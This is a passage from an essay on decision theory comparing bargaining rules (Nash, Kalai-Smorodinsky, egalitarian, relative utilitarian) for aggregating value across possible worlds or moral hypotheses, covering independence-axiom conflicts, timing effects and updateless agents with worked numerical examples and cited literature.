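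A possible world has no attitude towards the breakdown of talks, so the result needs a different interpretation. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find the result puzzling even when the bargainers are people, because risk aversion changes how they split a dollar although the split involves no risk. Roth attributed this to the "strategic risk" that the bargainers will fail to agree, but the model does not include this risk. Volij and Winter replace expected utility with Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which value is linear in money and attitudes to risk affect only how people weigh probabilities. Under this theory, changes in risk aversion do not affect the Nash split between two risk-averse bargainers.

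This suggests that the result comes from the curvature of value, which has a clear meaning for worlds and hypotheses. If the two sides in the tariff example were equally likely hypotheses sharing a budget, the Nash solution would give the one with square-root utility a third of the money. That third already achieves 58% of the most that hypothesis could get, while the linear one gets 67% of its maximum, so the smaller share may look like more of a penalty than it is.

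The result can reverse when agreements are risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that risk aversion can be an advantage if an agreement may leave a party worse off than no agreement would. Suppose Ann can invest her $36 in a venture with an even chance of losing it all. The venture is worth $40 to Ben, who pays Ann a fixed fee whatever happens. If Ann is risk neutral, she needs at least $18, and the Nash fee is $29. If her utility is the square root of her wealth, she needs at least $20.25, and the fee rises to about $29.80. Among possible worlds, this matters when the fallback is a safe status quo and the policy involves gambles within a world. A hypothesis with a utility function that is risk-averse about those gambles then gets better terms.

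Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the original result is also fragile, because it requires one bargainer to be more averse than the other to every risk. A bargainer who is more averse to almost every risk, but not to those involving breakdown or outcomes nearly as bad, can still get the better deal against every opponent. In a version of their example, one party's utility rises steeply from 0 to 0.9 as its share of a pie grows from nothing to 10%, then rises linearly to 1 as its share grows to 100%. Against an opponent with linear utility, this party gets 10% of the pie under both Nash and KS. A party with square-root utility gets 33% under Nash and 38% under KS against the same opponent, although it is more averse than the first party to every gamble between shares above 10%.

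Under Nash's solution, only risks over outcomes worse for the party than the solution matter in this comparison. The party in the example gets so little because it badly needs some agreement and hardly cares which. A small token would almost satisfy the analogous hypothesis, and giving it only that seems reasonable if its utilities are right. An agent that assigns utilities to outcomes under each hypothesis therefore has to be especially careful with outcomes near the fallback, including ones it would never choose.

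## Lotteries and the clash with expected utility theory

In the running example, the KS rule chooses a lottery between specialising for A and hedging, which gives each world an average of 61.5% of its ideal. The smallest share is 0% if the agent specialises for A and 50% if it hedges, so KS ranks the lottery above both of the policies it can lead to. An expected utility maximiser never has a preference like this, because it values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. It may toss a coin between two policies it values equally, but it would be just as happy to choose either one directly.

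The egalitarian rule also ranks its lottery above both of the policies it mixes. The Nash rule hedges without randomising, but it too ranks some lotteries above both of the policies they mix. For example, specialising for either world gives a Nash product of 0, while a fair coin toss between the two specialised policies gives 6 × 2.5 = 15.

Peitler uses a simpler case, in which an arbitrator has to give one indivisible item to either Carol or Dan, and the item is worth 1 to whoever gets it. All three rules tell the arbitrator to flip a coin, which gives each person an expected 0.5. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that this breaks the independence axiom. Giving Carol the item is the same as flipping a coin and giving it to her whether it lands heads or tails. A fair flip differs from this only on tails, when Dan gets the item. The arbitrator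 prefers the fair flip to giving Carol the item, so the axiom implies a preference for Dan over Carol. But the arbitrator also prefers the flip to giving Dan the item, which implies a preference for Carol over Dan.

The same contradiction arises for every Pareto-optimal rule that requires equal utilities in symmetric problems. The utilitarian rule avoids it because it ranks Carol, Dan and the flip equally.

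### Peitler's theorem

Peitler calls a bargaining rule rational if, in each problem, its selections are the top choices of some expected utility maximiser. Two axioms express this. "No benefit of randomization" requires that any option the rule selects when lotteries are unavailable is still selected when they become available. Convexity requires that if the rule selects two options and lotteries are available, it also selects every lottery between them. Randomising therefore never makes the group better off or worse off.

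Nash and KS fail the first axiom. Suppose two parties can each get up to 1, but they can't both get more than 0.4. Without lotteries, Nash selects (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), while the version of KS that Peitler uses selects (0.4, 0.4). With lotteries, both rules select only (0.7, 0.7). A version of KS that avoids waste would also fail, since it would select the same two points as Nash without lotteries and only (0.7, 0.7) with them.

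In the running example, KS and the egalitarian rule fail in the same way. Both choose the hedge when lotteries are unavailable, but no longer choose it with certainty when lotteries are available. Nash chooses the hedge in both cases. But if the hedge were worth only (6, 1), Nash would choose it without lotteries and, with lotteries, would replace it with a fair coin toss between the other two policies, which is worth (6, 2.5).

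By Peitler's theorem, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies these two axioms along with scale invariance, Pareto optimality, weak symmetry and weak IIA. Weak symmetry allows the arbitrator to give Carol the item if giving it to Dan is also allowed. Full symmetry is too strong without lotteries. If the options are (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), it requires choosing (0, 0). Weak IIA, which is closely related to Nakamura's axiom, applies only when removing options leaves the ideal point unchanged.

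For two parties, the proof resembles Nash's. In the running example, it goes like this:

1. Convert utilities into shares, which gives (1, 0), (0.5, 0.8) and (0, 1). The highest sum is 1.3, from the hedge.
2. Consider a different menu with the options (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1). Pareto optimality and weak symmetry require the rule to select both (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1).
3. Allow lotteries. Both options remain selected because randomising has no benefit, and by convexity so does every point on the line between them. Every point on this line has shares adding up to 1.3.
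4. Return to the real problem. It fits inside the region from step 3, has the same ideal point and touches the line only at the hedge. By weak IIA, the rule selects the hedge.

Peitler gets the ordinary utilitarian rule instead by dropping scale invariance and strengthening weak IIA to full IIA. For worlds that aren't equally likely, dropping weak symmetry isn't enough to get a weighted version of relative utilitarianism, because a rule could still break every tie in favour of one party. Adding continuity and a form of the independence axiom excludes such rules. If the weights are the probabilities, weighted relative utilitarianism hedges whenever A's probability is between about 29% and 62%.

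### Why the coin flip seems fair

Most people would probably flip the coin for Carol and Dan. Peitler thinks this intuition comes at least partly from things the model leaves out. Carol may mind losing a public coin flip less than being passed over, and may enjoy the item more if Dan had a chance at it. If so, the public flip leads to better outcomes than a direct award, and an expected utility maximiser can prefer it. To exclude these effects, Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator flips the coin in secret. A coin is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Real arbitrators seem comfortable with unequal results. Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association, which says its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases.

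The first explanation gives an agent no reason to randomise between possible worlds, because worlds don't resent being passed over. The worry about bias is more relevant when the parties are moral theories, since an agent may be tempted to favour the least demanding one.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used an example like the indivisible item against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, arguing that a coin flip gives the loser a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that Diamond's preference for the flip conflicts with statewise dominance as well as expected utility theory. Statewise dominance is the principle that a plan can't be better overall if it isn't better in any state. If the arbitrator thinks it equally good for Carol or Dan to have the item, the result is exactly as good as giving it to Carol directly, however the coin lands,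 so preferring the flip violates the principle.

Harsanyi replied that Carol and Dan have already been through a lottery, because chance decided who would be born in which position. Whether this should satisfy Dan is debatable, but the reply works well for possible worlds. If A and B are equally likely, B already has an even chance of being the actual world, and specialising for A doesn't change that. Chance doesn't decide which of several rival hypotheses about value is true, so Diamond's objection still applies to them.

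### Garrabrant's case against independence

Garrabrant accepts that the Nash rule conflicts with the independence axiom and rejects the axiom. Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They plan to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta otherwise, because Bob already does so well in the California case.

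Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers lead the Nash rule to make these choices, with a fallback of 0 for both:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| California (worth 4 to Alice, 10 to Bob) if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.2 | 36.1 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.8 | 35.2 |

Mixing both cities with the same 80% chance of California reverses the couple's preference between them, which the independence axiom forbids.

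The standard objection is that someone could turn the couple into a money pump, charging them repeatedly for trades that leave them back where they started. Suppose they start with the plan that ends in Boston. They pay a little to replace Boston with Atlanta. Then the job offer falls through, and they compare the two cities again and pay to switch back to Boston.

Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't make the second payment. They chose Atlanta for the case where the offer fails, and an updateless couple keeps to that plan because it still counts the worlds where Bob got the job. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows from two assumptions, that agents carry out their plans and that each choice depends only on what is still possible. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* explains that Garrabrant's reply gives up the second assumption. An agent that keeps only the first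 can violate independence without paying for pointless trades. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

Even a single coin toss requires some resoluteness. If the KS lottery selects specialising for A, the feasible set is the same as it was before the toss. An agent that reapplied KS after each toss would therefore have a reason to reject every result, and would keep tossing without ever acting.

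Another way to avoid a series of bad trades is to predict one's later choices and plan around them. A couple that knows it will choose Boston if the offer fails won't pay for a plan that ends in Atlanta. But it has to settle for a plan it likes less, and it would pay someone to hold it to the better one. Elliott Thornley pointed out in reply to the essay that such an agent can pay for something it could have had for free, which is a money pump on the usual definition.

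Thornley also cites a dilemma from Gustafsson. When the offer fails, a resolute couple either prefers Boston and acts against its preference, or has come to prefer Atlanta, in which case it no longer has the preferences it was defending. The couple can reply that its preferences were always about whole plans, so they didn't change when the offer failed. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the preferences were reasonable.

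Garrabrant makes the stronger claim, in a comment that the essay quotes, that every known argument for utility functions assumes that agents stop caring about worlds they have ruled out. The essay's discussion of Benja Fallenstein suggests that this goes too far. Fallenstein defends independence for an agent that compares plans covering every possible situation. Such an agent can maximise expected utility from its starting viewpoint without ever updating. Updatelessness therefore protects an agent that violates independence but gives the agent no reason to do so; in the couple's case, the reason is fairness to Alice.

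Some readers thought the couple could be fair without violating the axiom. Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they end up in Boston. Garrabrant agrees that this would be better if they could transfer utility efficiently, but assumes that they can't, and possible worlds can't either. Another proposal includes the job offer in the description of the outcome, so that "Atlanta after a failed offer" has its own utility. This works as long as the chance of an offer stays at 80%. If the chance were below one third, the couple would go to Boston after a failed offer under the Nash rule, so the new outcome's utility would have to depend on how likely the offer had been. Including that probability in the outcome as well would preserve the axiom, but the axiom would then allow almost any pattern of choices. *On The Independence Axiom* makes the same objection to enriched outcomes in general.

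### Agents that would refuse to merge

Dai (2008) reached a similar conclusion in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, using an example of two AIs. One wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each assigns utility 1 to success and 0 to failure. They could avoid a destructive war by merging into a new AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

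Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge into a successor that can make either enough paperclips with probability 92% or enough staples with probability 90%. If the successor weights the two goals equally, it makes only paperclips, so the staple AI refuses to merge. Both AIs might accept a successor that tosses a coin to choose between the goals, which gives them a 46% and a 45% chance of success. But an expected utility maximiser won't strictly prefer that toss, so the AIs may be able to agree only on a successor that violates expected utility theory.

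A reader proposed that the AIs first toss a trusted coin and then build a successor with the winner's goal. The successor is an ordinary expected utility maximiser, although such an agent still wouldn't insist on tossing the coin. This solution works well for paperclips and staples because there is no useful compromise between them. In the running example, tossing a coin for control of the agent gives (6, 2.5), whereas hedging can give (6, 4), so A and B would do better to agree on a policy before handing over control.

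In Dai's other example, which involves beliefs, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 to them if they spend it elsewhere. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either, and leave the safe alone. The AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

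This is weaker evidence against expected utility theory, because the AIs agree that trying is worthwhile for reasons that can't both be right. Mongin and Pivato call this spurious unanimity. They report Mongin's 1995 theorem that no expected utility maximiser can respect all the shared preferences of two people who have different utility functions and different beliefs, if those people rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. An agent that is uncertain only about values can avoid the problem by using the same probabilities for factual questions under every hypothesis.

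### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights

With shared probabilities, the conflict between the bargaining rules and expected utility theory follows from Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose the agent's and each party's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent whenever every party is, and prefers one option to another whenever some party does and no party has the opposite preference. Then the agent's utility is W = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where every weight aᵢ is positive.

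The running example shows why. A lottery that specialises for A with probability 5/13 and for B with probability 8/13 gives the two worlds expected utilities of (4.62, 3.08). A lottery that hedges with probability 10/13 and adopts no policy with probability 3/13 gives them the same expected utilities, so the agent must be indifferent between the two lotteries. If having no policy is worth 0 to the agent, the value of hedging must equal 0.5 times the value of specialising for A plus 0.8 times the value of specialising for B. Hedging also gives A 0.5 times the 12 it gets when the agent specialises for A, and gives B 0.8 times the 5 it gets when the agent specialises for B, so the agent is adding up the worlds' utilities with fixed weights. Peitler and Schlag prove the general theorem by finding pairs of lotteries like these.

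Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved for rival hypotheses with no common unit. Amartya Sen also objected that a utility function derived from preferences over lotteries may not measure how good things are for someone. A hypothesis about value could include a cautious ranking of gambles even if it gives every extra unit of value equal importance.

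Because the theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries, one choice isn't enough to show that an agent violates it. Any single Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. When the parties are possible worlds, this is closely related to complete class theorems in statistics, which say roughly that any policy worth considering is best for some prior. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that some of the weights may have to be zero. But if the agent has finitely many policies and can use any lottery over them, the weights can always be chosen to be all positive.

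A wasteful choice maximises a weighted sum only if some weight is zero. For example, when the egalitarian rule chooses (3, 3) although (9, 3) is available, A's weight must be zero.

The weights for the KS lottery are 40% for A and 60% for B. With these weights, specialising for A, hedging and the lottery all score 4.8, so an observer who saw the agent toss the coin couldn't tell whether it insisted on the lottery or was just breaking a tie.

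The difference shows if specialising for A becomes worth 12.5 instead of 12. With weights of 40% and 60%, it now scores 5, so an expected utility maximiser stops tossing the coin and specialises for A. KS still gives a lottery, now worth (7.58, 3.03), and A's weight has to fall to 38% to keep the options tied. When the only options are to specialise for A or for B, Nash likewise gives a fair coin toss whether B's policy is worth 5 or 2, although a tie requires A's weight to be 29% in the first case and 14% in the second.

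Relative utilitarianism doesn't require lotteries, but its weights also shift, because it rescales the utilities whenever a party's ideal changes. Peitler's definition of rationality permits this by allowing different preferences in different problems. Peitler and Schlag describe a stricter version that sets each scale using all the alternatives that could ever arise. They recommend rescaling to the currently available alternatives for bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties can achieve, and using the fixed scale for policymakers who face a series of decisions. An agent choosing between moral theories over a lifetime looks more like the policymaker.

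An agent can also use the Nash rule once to set the weights and then keep them. When Alice and Bob bargain over whole plans, Alice expects 4.4 and Bob 8.2, so at the Nash point one unit for Bob counts for about 0.54 units for Alice. If the job offer fails, choosing Atlanta over Boston gives Alice 2 more units and costs Bob 3, which count for only about 1.6 of Alice's. The couple therefore still prefers Atlanta, and neither a penny nor a fresh comparison of the two cities will change that. *Geometric UDT* likewise claims to respect expected utility theory while using the Nash rule. But the weights depend on when the couple bargains. If they had waited until after the offer failed, each would have expected 4 from Boston, their units would have counted equally, and they would have moved to Boston.

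## Choosing before or after the facts are known

The Atlanta–Boston couple ends up in a different city depending on whether it bargains before or after hearing about the job offer. Any agent that plans ahead can face the same problem when it knows its parties but not yet which options it will have. It can apply its rule once, in advance, to complete plans that cover every possible set of options, or it can wait and apply the rule only to the options it gets. When the two procedures disagree, an agent that planned early has a plan it would reject if it applied its rule again after learning its options.

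### Two examples

Suppose an agent is evenly split between two hypotheses about value, A and B, and will have a grant to give away next year. It can divide the money in any proportion. The fallback is worth 0 to both. There are two equally likely cases. In the first, the whole grant would be worth 2 to A or 1 to B, so the frontier is a straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 1). In the second, it would be worth 1 to A or 2 to B, so the frontier runs from (1, 0) to (0, 2).

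If an agent waits until the facts are known, Nash and KS both split the money equally in either case. The outcome is (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1), so the expected value for each hypothesis beforehand is 0.75. The egalitarian rule gives each about 0.67 in either case. If the agent chooses before the facts are known, it can plan to give the whole grant to whichever hypothesis assigns it more value. The outcome is then (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the expected value for each hypothesis is 1, and Nash, KS and the egalitarian rule all select this plan. The utilitarian rule gives these same expected values whether the agent chooses early or late.

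The improvement comes from a trade between the two cases. Starting from equal splits, B gives up 0.5 in the first case so that A gains 1, and A does the same for B in the second. A late chooser misses this trade because it looks at one case at a time.

Choosing early doesn't always help both parties. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent will face the running example and an even chance that it will instead have a policy worth 12 to both parties. Every rule takes the 12s if they are available, so only the choice in the running example varies:

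| Rule | Late choice in the running example | Early choice in the running example | Overall expectation, late | Overall expectation, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (12, 0) | (12, 0) | (12, 6) | (12, 6) |
| Nash | (6, 4) | (9, 2) | (9, 8) | (10.5, 7) |
| KS | (7.38, 3.08) | (8.36, 2.42) | (9.69, 7.54) | (10.18, 7.21) |
| Egalitarian | (4.29, 4.29) | (4.29, 4.29) | (8.14, 8.14) | (8.14, 8.14) |
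| Relative utilitarian | (6, 4) | (12, 0) | (9, 8) | (12, 6) |

Under Nash, B expects 8 if the agent waits and only 7 if it plans ahead. The Nash rule gives a party less weight the more it stands to gain overall. In the running example alone, A would gain 1.5 units for each unit B gave up. At the hedge, Nash counts these as equal, so the agent has no reason to move. Once the possible 12s are included, hedging gives expectations of 9 for A and 8 for B, and one unit for B counts as much as only 1.125 units for A. The agent therefore shifts towards A until the expectations reach 10.5 and 7, where one unit for B again counts as much as 1.5 for A. If the chance of the 12s is two thirds or more, the agent specialises for A outright.

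### Myerson's two theorems

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about which rules can avoid these effects. Let S and T be two feasible sets, let λ be the probability of facing S, and let F(S) be the outcome that rule F chooses from S. The expected utilities of all possible plans form a third set, λS + (1 − λ)T. Linearity requires that

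F(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λF(S) + (1 − λ)F(T).

This means that choosing early gives every party exactly what it would have expected from choosing late. Concavity replaces the equals sign with ≥ for each party, so no party expects to lose by choosing early, and some or all may expect to gain.

According to the first theorem, a Pareto-optimal rule that satisfies linearity must be utilitarian. The grant example shows why. Under the Nash solution, two units for A trade against one for B in the first case, and one for A against two for B in the second. Whenever the rates differ, the agent can make both parties better off by favouring each one where doing so takes less from the other. The average of the late choices is then not Pareto optimal, so it can't match a Pareto-optimal early choice. To avoid this, a rule has to use the same rate in every problem, which means maximising a sum with fixed weights.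 The theorem doesn't assume symmetry, so the weights can be the parties' probabilities.

The second theorem weakens linearity to concavity and adds IIA. The rule must then be either utilitarian or egalitarian, including weighted egalitarian rules. The egalitarian rule satisfies concavity for a simple reason. Suppose it would give both parties 3 in one problem and 5 in another, and the two problems are equally likely. The parties could plan in advance to make those choices, which would give each an expected 4. Applied before the facts are known, the egalitarian rule picks the best plan with equal gains, so it gives each party at least 4. Nash satisfies Pareto optimality and IIA, so it must violate concavity, as B's loss in the second example shows.

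For an agent whose parties share no unit of value, this is bad news, because both of the surviving rules need one.

### Timing without a common unit

Such an agent can use a weaker condition. In *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, Baris (2018) replaces IIA with weak linearity, keeps Nash's other three axioms, and obtains relative utilitarianism. Peitler explains weak linearity as a consistency requirement on an arbitrator who doesn't yet know the bargaining problem. The arbitrator plans an outcome for each problem that might arise, and the plan's expected utilities must be the solution to the expected problem.

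Relative utilitarianism can't satisfy this for every pair of problems. In the second example, planning ahead lowers B's expectation from 8 to 6. The chance of a 12 for B raises B's ideal from 5 to an expected 8.5 but leaves A's at 12, so each unit for B becomes a smaller share of its ideal. When the ideal point is the same in every possible problem, the conversion from units to shares never changes, so the early and late choices agree (ignoring ties).

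In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato (2007) asks which rule a person should want if she expects a long run of bargains whose details she can't predict. She is equally likely to have each role, such as landlord or tenant. Whatever kinds of problem she expects, the utilitarian rule gives her the highest expected utility. Among scale-invariant rules, relative utilitarianism does best, provided the size of the stakes is independent of the rest of the problem and has the same average for every role. Her average gain is then the average stake multiplied by her average share, so she wants the rule that maximises the sum of the shares.

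For example, suppose three policies give the two roles shares of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.7) and (0, 1). Relative utilitarianism picks the first, so someone with an even chance of either role expects 70% of her ideal gain. Nash gives her 67% and KS 66%, because both mix the first two policies.

Pivato calls the assumptions about the stakes fairly restrictive. Without them, the best rule still maximises a weighted sum, but its weights can vary with the shape of the problem. An agent with several hypotheses about value faces a further difficulty, because the hypotheses may not alternate between roles. If A always has the first role in this example, A gets 100% of its ideal gain every time and B gets 40%.

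Pivato also gives an argument that doesn't rely on taking turns, in which an arbitrator ranks bargaining rules by three principles. A rule that is better for everyone ranks higher, the ranking is consistent when rules are mixed at random, and all dictatorships rank equally. No rule can then rank above relative utilitarianism, because the third principle makes A's whole ideal gain count the same as B's, and the second makes half of an ideal gain count half as much. Pivato doubts that real bargainers would accept the third principle, since even champions of democracy tend to find their own dictatorship "not quite as evil" as someone else's. A neutral arbitrator could accept it, and so could an agent that finds its hypotheses equally credible. But an agent that is 99% sure of A has no reason to rank the two dictatorships equally.

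### Evidence about which world is actual

So far the news has changed the agent's options. When the parties are possible worlds, evidence often changes their probabilities instead. Suppose the agent in the running example will see a forecast before it acts, and the forecast is correct 75% of the time in either world. A forecast of A raises A's probability from 50% to 75%, and a forecast of B lowers it to 25%.

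An agent that applies weighted Nash after the forecast chooses (9, 2) if the forecast predicts A and (6, 4) if it predicts B. The forecast is correct three times out of four in either world, so the expected value is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 6 = 8.25 in A and 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5 in B. An agent that applies the same rule before the forecast plans to specialise for whichever world the forecast predicts. The expected value is then higher in both worlds, at 0.75 × 12 = 9 in A and 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 in B.

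| Rule | Chosen after the forecast | Chosen before the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | (10.5, 3) | (10.5, 3) |
| Weighted Nash | (8.25, 3.5) | (9, 3.75) |
| KS | (7.38, 3.08) | (9, 3.75) |
| Egalitarian | (4.29, 4.29) | (4.70, 4.70) |
| Weighted relative utilitarian | (9, 3.75) | (9, 3.75) |

Planning ahead improves the results of KS and the egalitarian rule because both ignore the forecast when applied after it. Relative utilitarianism passes here because the ideal point stays at (12, 5). Expected utility maximisation passes in general because a plan's value is the average of its values after each forecast, so the best plan contains the best action after each one.

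John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1972 theory covers bargaining between people who know things about themselves that the other side doesn't. Each person may be one of several types, which differ in what they want or know. The theory gives every type its own factor in Nash's product, raised to the power of that type's probability. If a negotiator is equally likely to be either of two types, a plan worth 16 to one type and 1 to the other contributes 4 to the product, while a plan worth 6 to both contributes 6. With only one negotiator, the formula is the weighted Nash rule, with types in place of possible worlds. Treutlein discusses the axioms behind the formula in connection with cooperation between agents who are unsure of each other's values.

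Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalises Nash's solution differently. One of his axioms, probability invariance, lets probabilities matter only through their products with utilities. Harsanyi and Selten's exponents violate this axiom because they let probabilities affect the solution separately from those products.

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) finds both solutions unsuitable for bargainers with private fallbacks and limited ability to commit, because the solutions generally select inefficient outcomes. It also rejects maximising total expected utility before the types are known, arguing that this neglects fairness between the types of a single player. The inefficiency is less of a concern for an agent weighing its own hypotheses, because none of the information is private. The fairness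 objection still applies, and it is much the same reason someone might have for using Nash across possible worlds.

### When the fallback is uncertain

An agent may know all its options but not what will happen if it adopts none of them. Suppose the fallback in the running example is equally likely to be (0, 2) or (6, 0). The agent can wait to find out, or settle immediately using the average fallback, (3, 1):

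| Rule | Expected result of waiting | Result of settling early |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (7.5, 3) | (6.75, 3.5) |
| KS | (7.5, 3) | (7.41, 3.06) |
| Egalitarian | (5.49, 3.49) | (6, 4) |

A would rather wait under Nash and KS, but both parties gain by settling early under the egalitarian rule. They gain for the same reason that the rule satisfies Myerson's concavity condition.

The corresponding axiom is disagreement point concavity, which requires that every party be at least as happy to settle now, on the basis of expected payoffs, as to wait until the uncertainty is resolved (Bossert and Peters 1999, *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*). Thomson and Chun (1990), among others, studied this condition and related ones in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*.

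Nash passes a weaker test, which requires that if two possible fallbacks lead to the same choice, so does any average of them. For example, (0, 0) and (0, 2) both lead to the hedge, and so does (0, 1). *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) uses axioms about uncertain fallbacks to characterise a family of rules that includes Nash, the egalitarian rule and its leximin version. The family also includes the Kalai–Rosenthal rule, which is the version of KS that computes the ideal point over the whole feasible set.

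Bossert and Peters consider parties that have no probabilities for the possible fallbacks and judge an uncertain bargain by the smallest gain it might bring them. They show that a Pareto-optimal rule is efficient by this standard only if a change in the fallback never raises one party's gain while lowering another's. The Nash rule doesn't meet this condition. It gives gains of (6, 2) when the fallback is (0, 2) and (5, 3.33) when the fallback is (2, 0), so A can count on 5 and B on 2. If the agent instead chose bargains with gains of (5.5, 2.08) in the first case and (5.5, 3) in the second, A could count on 5.5 and B on 2.08. The egalitarian rule meets the condition because a change in the fallback always raises or lowers all gains together.

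### Can an updateless agent ignore the timing effect?

An updateless agent always chooses early, but it avoids the timing problem only if it keeps to its plan. Suppose it uses Nash in the grant example and plans to give the whole grant to whichever hypothesis assigns it more value. In the first case, the plan gives (2, 0), but if the agent applies Nash again at that point, it prefers (1, 0.5). In the second case, it would likewise replace (0, 2) with (0.5, 1). Each revision follows the rule, but a policy of making them lowers both hypotheses' expectations from 1 to 0.75.

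The same objection applies to ex-ante prioritarianism, the view that raising a person's expected well-being matters more the lower it is. It ranks prospects by the sum of f(expected utility) over everyone affected, where f rises more and more slowly. If f is the logarithm, this is the Nash rule with a fallback of zero. If f is the square root, revising the plan in the grant example leaves each party with an expected utility of 0.83, still below 1. Following the view at each choice can therefore make everyone's prospects worse.

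An agent that judges policies by their worst case can also reverse its preference when it learns more. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) considers an agent that consults several experts and picks the policy whose lowest expected utility across the experts is highest. This agent can regret its choice whatever it learns. Suppose a bet pays 10 if a coin has landed heads and nothing otherwise, and declining it pays 4. Before the agent sees the coin, a light will turn red or green. Two experts agree that heads has a 50% chance, but one thinks red means heads and the other thinks green does. Both value the bet at 5, so the agent accepts it. Whichever colour the light turns, one expert then values the bet at 0, and the agent wishes it had declined. To avoid this, the paper proposes replacing the experts' opinions with mixtures of their updated beliefs.

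Instead of committing, an agent can plan around its later choices, but this has a further drawback. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) points out, in an objection to a form of egalitarianism that avoids unknown probabilities, that such an agent escapes dynamic inconsistency but violates IIA. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) finds that, under some weak conditions, an agent using minimax regret can also avoid preference reversals by always measuring regret against the same menu.

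An updateless agent avoids these inconsistencies by committing in advance. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) suggests that resolute choice may also prevent them for theories that don't just add up value across individuals. Pivato's result also depends on commitment. Once a person knows which problem she faces, she would probably do better under some other scale-invariant rule, so everyone must commit in advance and defection must carry a penalty.

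But commitment makes the result depend on the agent's initial probabilities. In the example with the possible 12s, early Nash hedges if the agent initially gave the 12s no chance. It chooses (7, 3.33) if the agent gave them a 25% chance, (9, 2) at 50% and (12, 0) at two thirds. The agent knows by the time it acts that the 12s never arrived, yet B may still get nothing because they might have. This is defensible if the initial probability was well founded, but an arbitrary probability makes B's share arbitrary too. The utilitarian choice is (12, 0) regardless of this particular probability.

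A starting viewpoint can also exclude later values. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) discusses a known result that, when preferences change over time, dynamic consistency and some mild axioms together make the preferences held in the first period decisive for all later periods. The paper treats this as a strong reason not to let dynamic consistency determine a long-term policy, since preferences in later periods should count as well. An updateless agent has the same problem if it thinks of a new moral theory after fixing its policy. Unless the original bargain set something aside for unknown theories, the new one gets nothing, and reopening the bargain to include it brings back the timing effect.

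## Rules defended for updateless agents and for cooperation across worlds

An updateless agent compares whole plans, so each of its hypotheses needs a utility function over combined outcomes, which specify what happens in every possible world. Suppose two hypotheses have utility functions U and V and do not differ on the facts. By Harsanyi's theorem, an expected utility maximiser that never chooses a plan when another has higher expected utility under both U and V must maximise aU + bV for some weights a and b. A weighted sum is therefore the default for updateless agents, and anyone who defends another rule has to explain what is wrong with the weighted sum.

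The argument doesn't determine the weights. When each hypothesis's utility depends only on its own world, the weights work like probabilities. An agent that thinks worlds A and B are equally likely and cares about them equally makes the same choices as one that gives A a 25% chance but cares three times as much about A as about B. Abram Demski, who wrote *Geometric UDT*, says in a comment that probabilities in this setting feel more like a measure of how much the agent cares about each branch of possibility.

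The default also needs a qualification, because *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum is inappropriate when the parties have different beliefs. Suppose two parties both want a prize worth 1, and a light is about to turn red or green. The first is 90% sure of red, and the second is 90% sure of green. If the agent awards the prize to the first party on red and to the second on green, each expects 0.9, compared with 0.5 from a coin toss. After a red light, the agent acts as though the first party counted nine times as much as the second. In general, each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that party gave to what the agent has observed. An updateless agent can plan this in advance, so its behaviour may look like learning even though it never updates.

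### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's essay starts from a worry about building superintelligent machines. People may want such a machine to be updateless and to learn human values from evidence, but it isn't obvious that a machine can do both.

In Demski's example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. The machine will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies (the "puppy universe"), and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The table lists the value according to the puppy hypothesis first.

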